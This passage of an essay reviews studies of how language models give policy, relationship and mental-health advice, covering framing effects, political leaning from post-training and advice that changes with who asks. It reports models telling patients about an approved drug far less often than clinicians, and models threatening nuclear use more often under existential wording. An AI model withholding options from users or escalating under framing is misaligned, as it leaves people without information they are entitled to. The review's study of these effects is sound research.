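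The models' schedules limited infections and deaths better than the states' real policies, travel rules based on expert experience, or random schedules. In Texas, for example, deaths were 33% lower than under the real policies. We can't tell from this whether the models were stricter than the officials, who could also require masks and limit gatherings.

In two further experiments, each model had to pick one state every two weeks. In one experiment it halved arrivals from that state, and in the other it screened the state's travellers. Halving arrivals cut deaths in Texas by 41% and screening cut them by 16%. But halving raised infections in Arizona and Virginia by more than 10%, because the diverted travellers went there. Shi and colleagues set the measure in each experiment, so no model chose between the mild one and the strong one. The instructions also made slowing the pandemic the objective,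 which gave the models little reason to consider the harm restrictions do to people.

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, tested open-ended policy advice. They removed the recommendations from ten papers on social security in China and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones based on the remaining text. Experts then compared these with the original recommendations. The models were good at designing policy systematically, but weaker at balancing the interests of different groups and controlling financial risks.

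An advisor with those weaknesses could easily recommend too large a reform, because it would underestimate the reform's costs and the harm to people who lose out. But a systematic plan can be gradual, and Ke and colleagues didn't compare how large or reversible the proposals were. The models also had to recommend something, so their answers can't show how often they would have left a policy alone.

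Two other comparisons measure agreement with people. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested how models rank homeless people for help. The models' rankings had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with the official scoring systems, and they poorly predicted who received help. A ranking only decides who comes first for a limited supply of help, so it can't reveal a preference for stronger measures. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared models with Chilean citizens who chose between pairs of policy proposals. The models agreed with the citizens 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and a simple prediction from each proposal's popularity did better. Rating the 90 proposals for how drastic and paternalistic they are could show whether the models favoured stronger or milder proposals when they disagreed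 with the citizens.

None of these four studies appears to have measured or varied the models' baseline estimate. In the first two, the models received detailed facts about the problem, which makes a pessimistic estimate from training less likely to affect the advice. In OptimismBench, the models' tilt disappeared when a scenario stated the probability. Advice to a minister who asks a short question without any figures would depend much more on the model's baseline estimate.

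### The same facts in darker words

The way someone describes a problem might also make a model's advice more drastic, even if the model's estimate stays the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. They described the odds of a good result in two equivalent ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

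The two wordings produced different answers in 32.4% of cases. Direct switches between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. When the prompt mentioned failure, the most common change was from "uncertain" to "no", followed by "yes" to "uncertain", and these two made up 92% of the changes. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer 63% of the time, and the other six models 22% to 33% of the time. People who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording the model was given found that the failure wording led to more directive advice and made the action sound riskier.

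Darker wording made the models more forceful but less willing to recommend acting. The prompts stated the probability of success, so the models didn't need to estimate it more pessimistically to become less willing. In a follow-up with three models, the researchers put the probabilities into a standard form, and the share of changed answers fell from 34% to 7%.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), darker wording seemed to have the opposite effect. The models chose between a safe option and a gamble, and they chose the safe option less often when the prompt described its result as lives lost instead of lives saved. For two of the six models, the difference was still 28 to 66 percentage points after the models had opened cards with extra information. Other research has found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of wording, so the effect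 may be limited to certain models.

The two results are compatible, because the wording made different things look bad. Zhang and colleagues described how an action might fail, which made it less attractive. In the experiment about lives, even the safe option was described as a certain loss, which made the gamble more attractive, as prospect theory would predict. Crisis language is more like the second experiment, because it usually describes the present as a loss that will continue unless the government acts. A report that called the present unbearable might therefore make a model more willing to gamble, although calling a reform risky would probably make it more hesitant.

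The closest policy test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), measured how often models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in imagined conflicts, with and without phrases that described the stakes as existential. With one set of phrases, DeepSeek's rate rose from 15.8% to 24.0%. Claude's rose from 9.6% to 10.7%, which could be chance. But the phrases also changed the scenario, since a country facing destruction has more reason to make threats. DeepSeek may have been responding to the higher stakes, the alarming language or both.

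To separate them, researchers would have to give a model the same statistics about a social problem in neutral and in crisis wording. No published study appears to have done this. They would also need to choose the words carefully, since alarming words often signal a political position. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that politically loaded terms moved models' answers toward the position the terms suggested, and that politically loaded premises usually did too. A minister who wrote that the pension system was "collapsing" might therefore get advice that favors whichever side usually uses that word.

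### Political leaning as another explanation

If a model favours strong government action, its political leaning could be the cause. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave models 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters and told them to answer as a voter would. On a scale fitted to the voters' answers, every model fell on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican's. The tilt was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, where the left generally wants the state to do more.

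Post-training seems to create much of this leaning, or at least bring it out. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions on a scale where the average strong Democrat scored −3.1 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. All three chat versions were further left than their base models, by 3.4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 2.9 for Falcon 3 and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. The base models mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter, while the chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

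A chat model could therefore recommend a large welfare programme while correctly estimating average life satisfaction at 7. Its disagreement with a conservative economist would be about what governments should do, and better figures on well-being might not change its recommendation.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that post-training moved three families of models to the left, although none became extreme. Base models are hard to measure, however. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop one that always chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that one model, OLMo 3, leaned in the same direction at successive training stages and differed only in how strongly. Pretraining may therefore create a leaning that the base model expresses poorly.

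The increase in consistency is less certain. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3% to 22% for Gemma and from 5% to 16% for Qwen. Gemma's overall consistency fell from 61% to 50%, but hardly changed when the researchers left out neutral and unsure answers. A model that often gives neutral answers is also less likely to recommend drastic government action.

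Pessimism and left-wing politics should have different effects on advice about crime. People who think crime is rising tend to want harsher punishment, so a model that had absorbed a generally dark view of society and the opinions that usually accompany it should favour tough policing as well as generous welfare. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that most models had only a very weak stance on law and order and generally opposed restrictive migration policy. This fits a left-wing leaning better than general pessimism, but doesn't rule out pessimism, because a writer can despair about poverty and the climate without worrying about crime. Some models also combine positions in unusual ways, such as Mistral Large, which was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

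These surveys are a weak guide to the advice models give, because the models answered with a single word while playing a voter, and most of the policies were ordinary proposals that many Americans support. The leaning may not influence users much either. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, conversations with models shifted voters' opinions when the researchers told the models to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect without that instruction. A minister who asks for a complete plan might be easier to influence than these voters, because the model would choose which options she sees.

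### When to leave a partner

Models' personal advice can be compared more directly with advice from people. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Tom van Nuenen compared four small models' answers to 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship-advice forum with the highest-voted suitable comment on each post. He counted expressions about leaving, such as "break up" and "walk away", and about staying, such as "work through" and "compromise". The leave ratio is the share of these expressions that were about leaving.

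He separately examined 153 posts where at least 70% of the forum's substantial comments used the language of leaving. Most of these posts involved abuse, discovered infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 posts where the forum agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's top comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
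| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the 153 posts, the models' average ratio was 0.46, about half the forum's. The ratio is based on word counts, so it isn't the share of answers that told the person to leave. For example, "communicate" counts as a word about staying, so an answer that explained how to communicate a decision to divorce would score 0.5. The measure still seems to get the direction right. Two people compared 50 pairs of answers, and whenever both saw a clear difference in how strongly the answers favoured leaving, they agreed on which favoured it more.

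The models' replies identified problems, using terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the forum did. In one post, a woman's husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the shop. The top comment told her to start planning to leave, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. Even on the 891 posts where all four models classified the problem as harmful, their leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum.

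The models' limit on directive advice seems less rigid than Van Nuenen concludes. He argues that they apply a ceiling however clear the case, but their ratios were 40% to 70% higher for the 153 clearest posts than for all posts. The forum's ratio was 50% higher, so the models responded to clearer cases about as much as the forum did, in proportion, but from a much lower starting point. The absolute gap widened partly because he had selected those posts for how strongly people favoured leaving, which guaranteed the forum a high score.

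Van Nuenen also stresses that the forum is an unusually directive standard of comparison. Its voting system rewards blunt, confident answers, and commenters hear only one side and can't check whether someone has the money to leave or anywhere to go. They may also agree most readily when a post fits a familiar story. Controlling behaviour was the topic of 28% of the posts where the forum agreed but only 8% of all posts. A friend or a counsellor would probably recommend leaving less often than the forum does, so the models may be closer to ordinary human advice than they appear in the table.

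The results count against the idea that these models push people toward drastic changes in their personal lives. They don't show whether the models are hopeful about relationships, since van Nuenen didn't ask for estimates. In a separate test on 500 posts, he told the models to answer as a forum commenter would, and the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%. So the models could give harsher advice but didn't by default. Developers' norms about users' autonomy may be one reason.

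A model that avoids drastic advice can still do harm by leaving someone in a bad situation. Ministral used phrases such as "understand his perspective" 32 times as often as the forum did, and a woman whose husband controls her may hear that advice as a recommendation to stay. Larger models may behave differently, and van Nuenen tested none from Anthropic.

### How advice depends on who asks

*Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, found that the recommendations for a case could depend on who described it. The researchers wrote each of 19 cases in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or other caregiver, and the patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians.

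The models also told patients about fewer options. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When simply asked what they would recommend, the models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians, but in only 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. In a separate task, 20 models that never suggested the drug to patients still rated it suitable for them, at +2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, and at +2.0 when a clinician described the case.

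Not telling a patient about a well-rated drug is mildly paternalistic, although she can't prescribe it to herself and the models usually sent her to someone who could. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers wrote the cases. The clinicians' versions always named the diagnosis, while most of the patients' and caregivers' versions only described symptoms. The models may have been less likely to suggest a drug when nobody had confirmed the condition.

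The models mostly suggested little treatment for people who didn't need it. For someone under ordinary stress, they suggested an average of 1.6 interventions, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. When they rated lists of treatments for this person, they rated doing nothing highest or tied for highest 93% of the time. For someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, they suggested an average of five interventions, and 54% of their answers recommended supportive therapy. A model that treated every sad story as a crisis would probably have suggested more interventions in both cases.

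The audit had no human advisors for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have recommended less. It cites earlier work in which the care models recommended cost about three times as much as the care the treating physicians chose. Like the triage results, this suggests that models may favour extra care more than doctors do, even when each recommendation is mild.

The form of the question mattered most for the most drastic treatment, deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. It appeared in 13% of answers about obsessive-compulsive disorder when the question was open and in 95% when the question was whether the model would recommend any procedures, even though the models rated it at −1.8 as a first choice. Nearly all the answers that mentioned it limited it to patients whom other treatments had not helped. Similarly, a model might suggest no emergency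 powers to a minister who asks what to do, but list some, with conditions, if she asks which ones to use.
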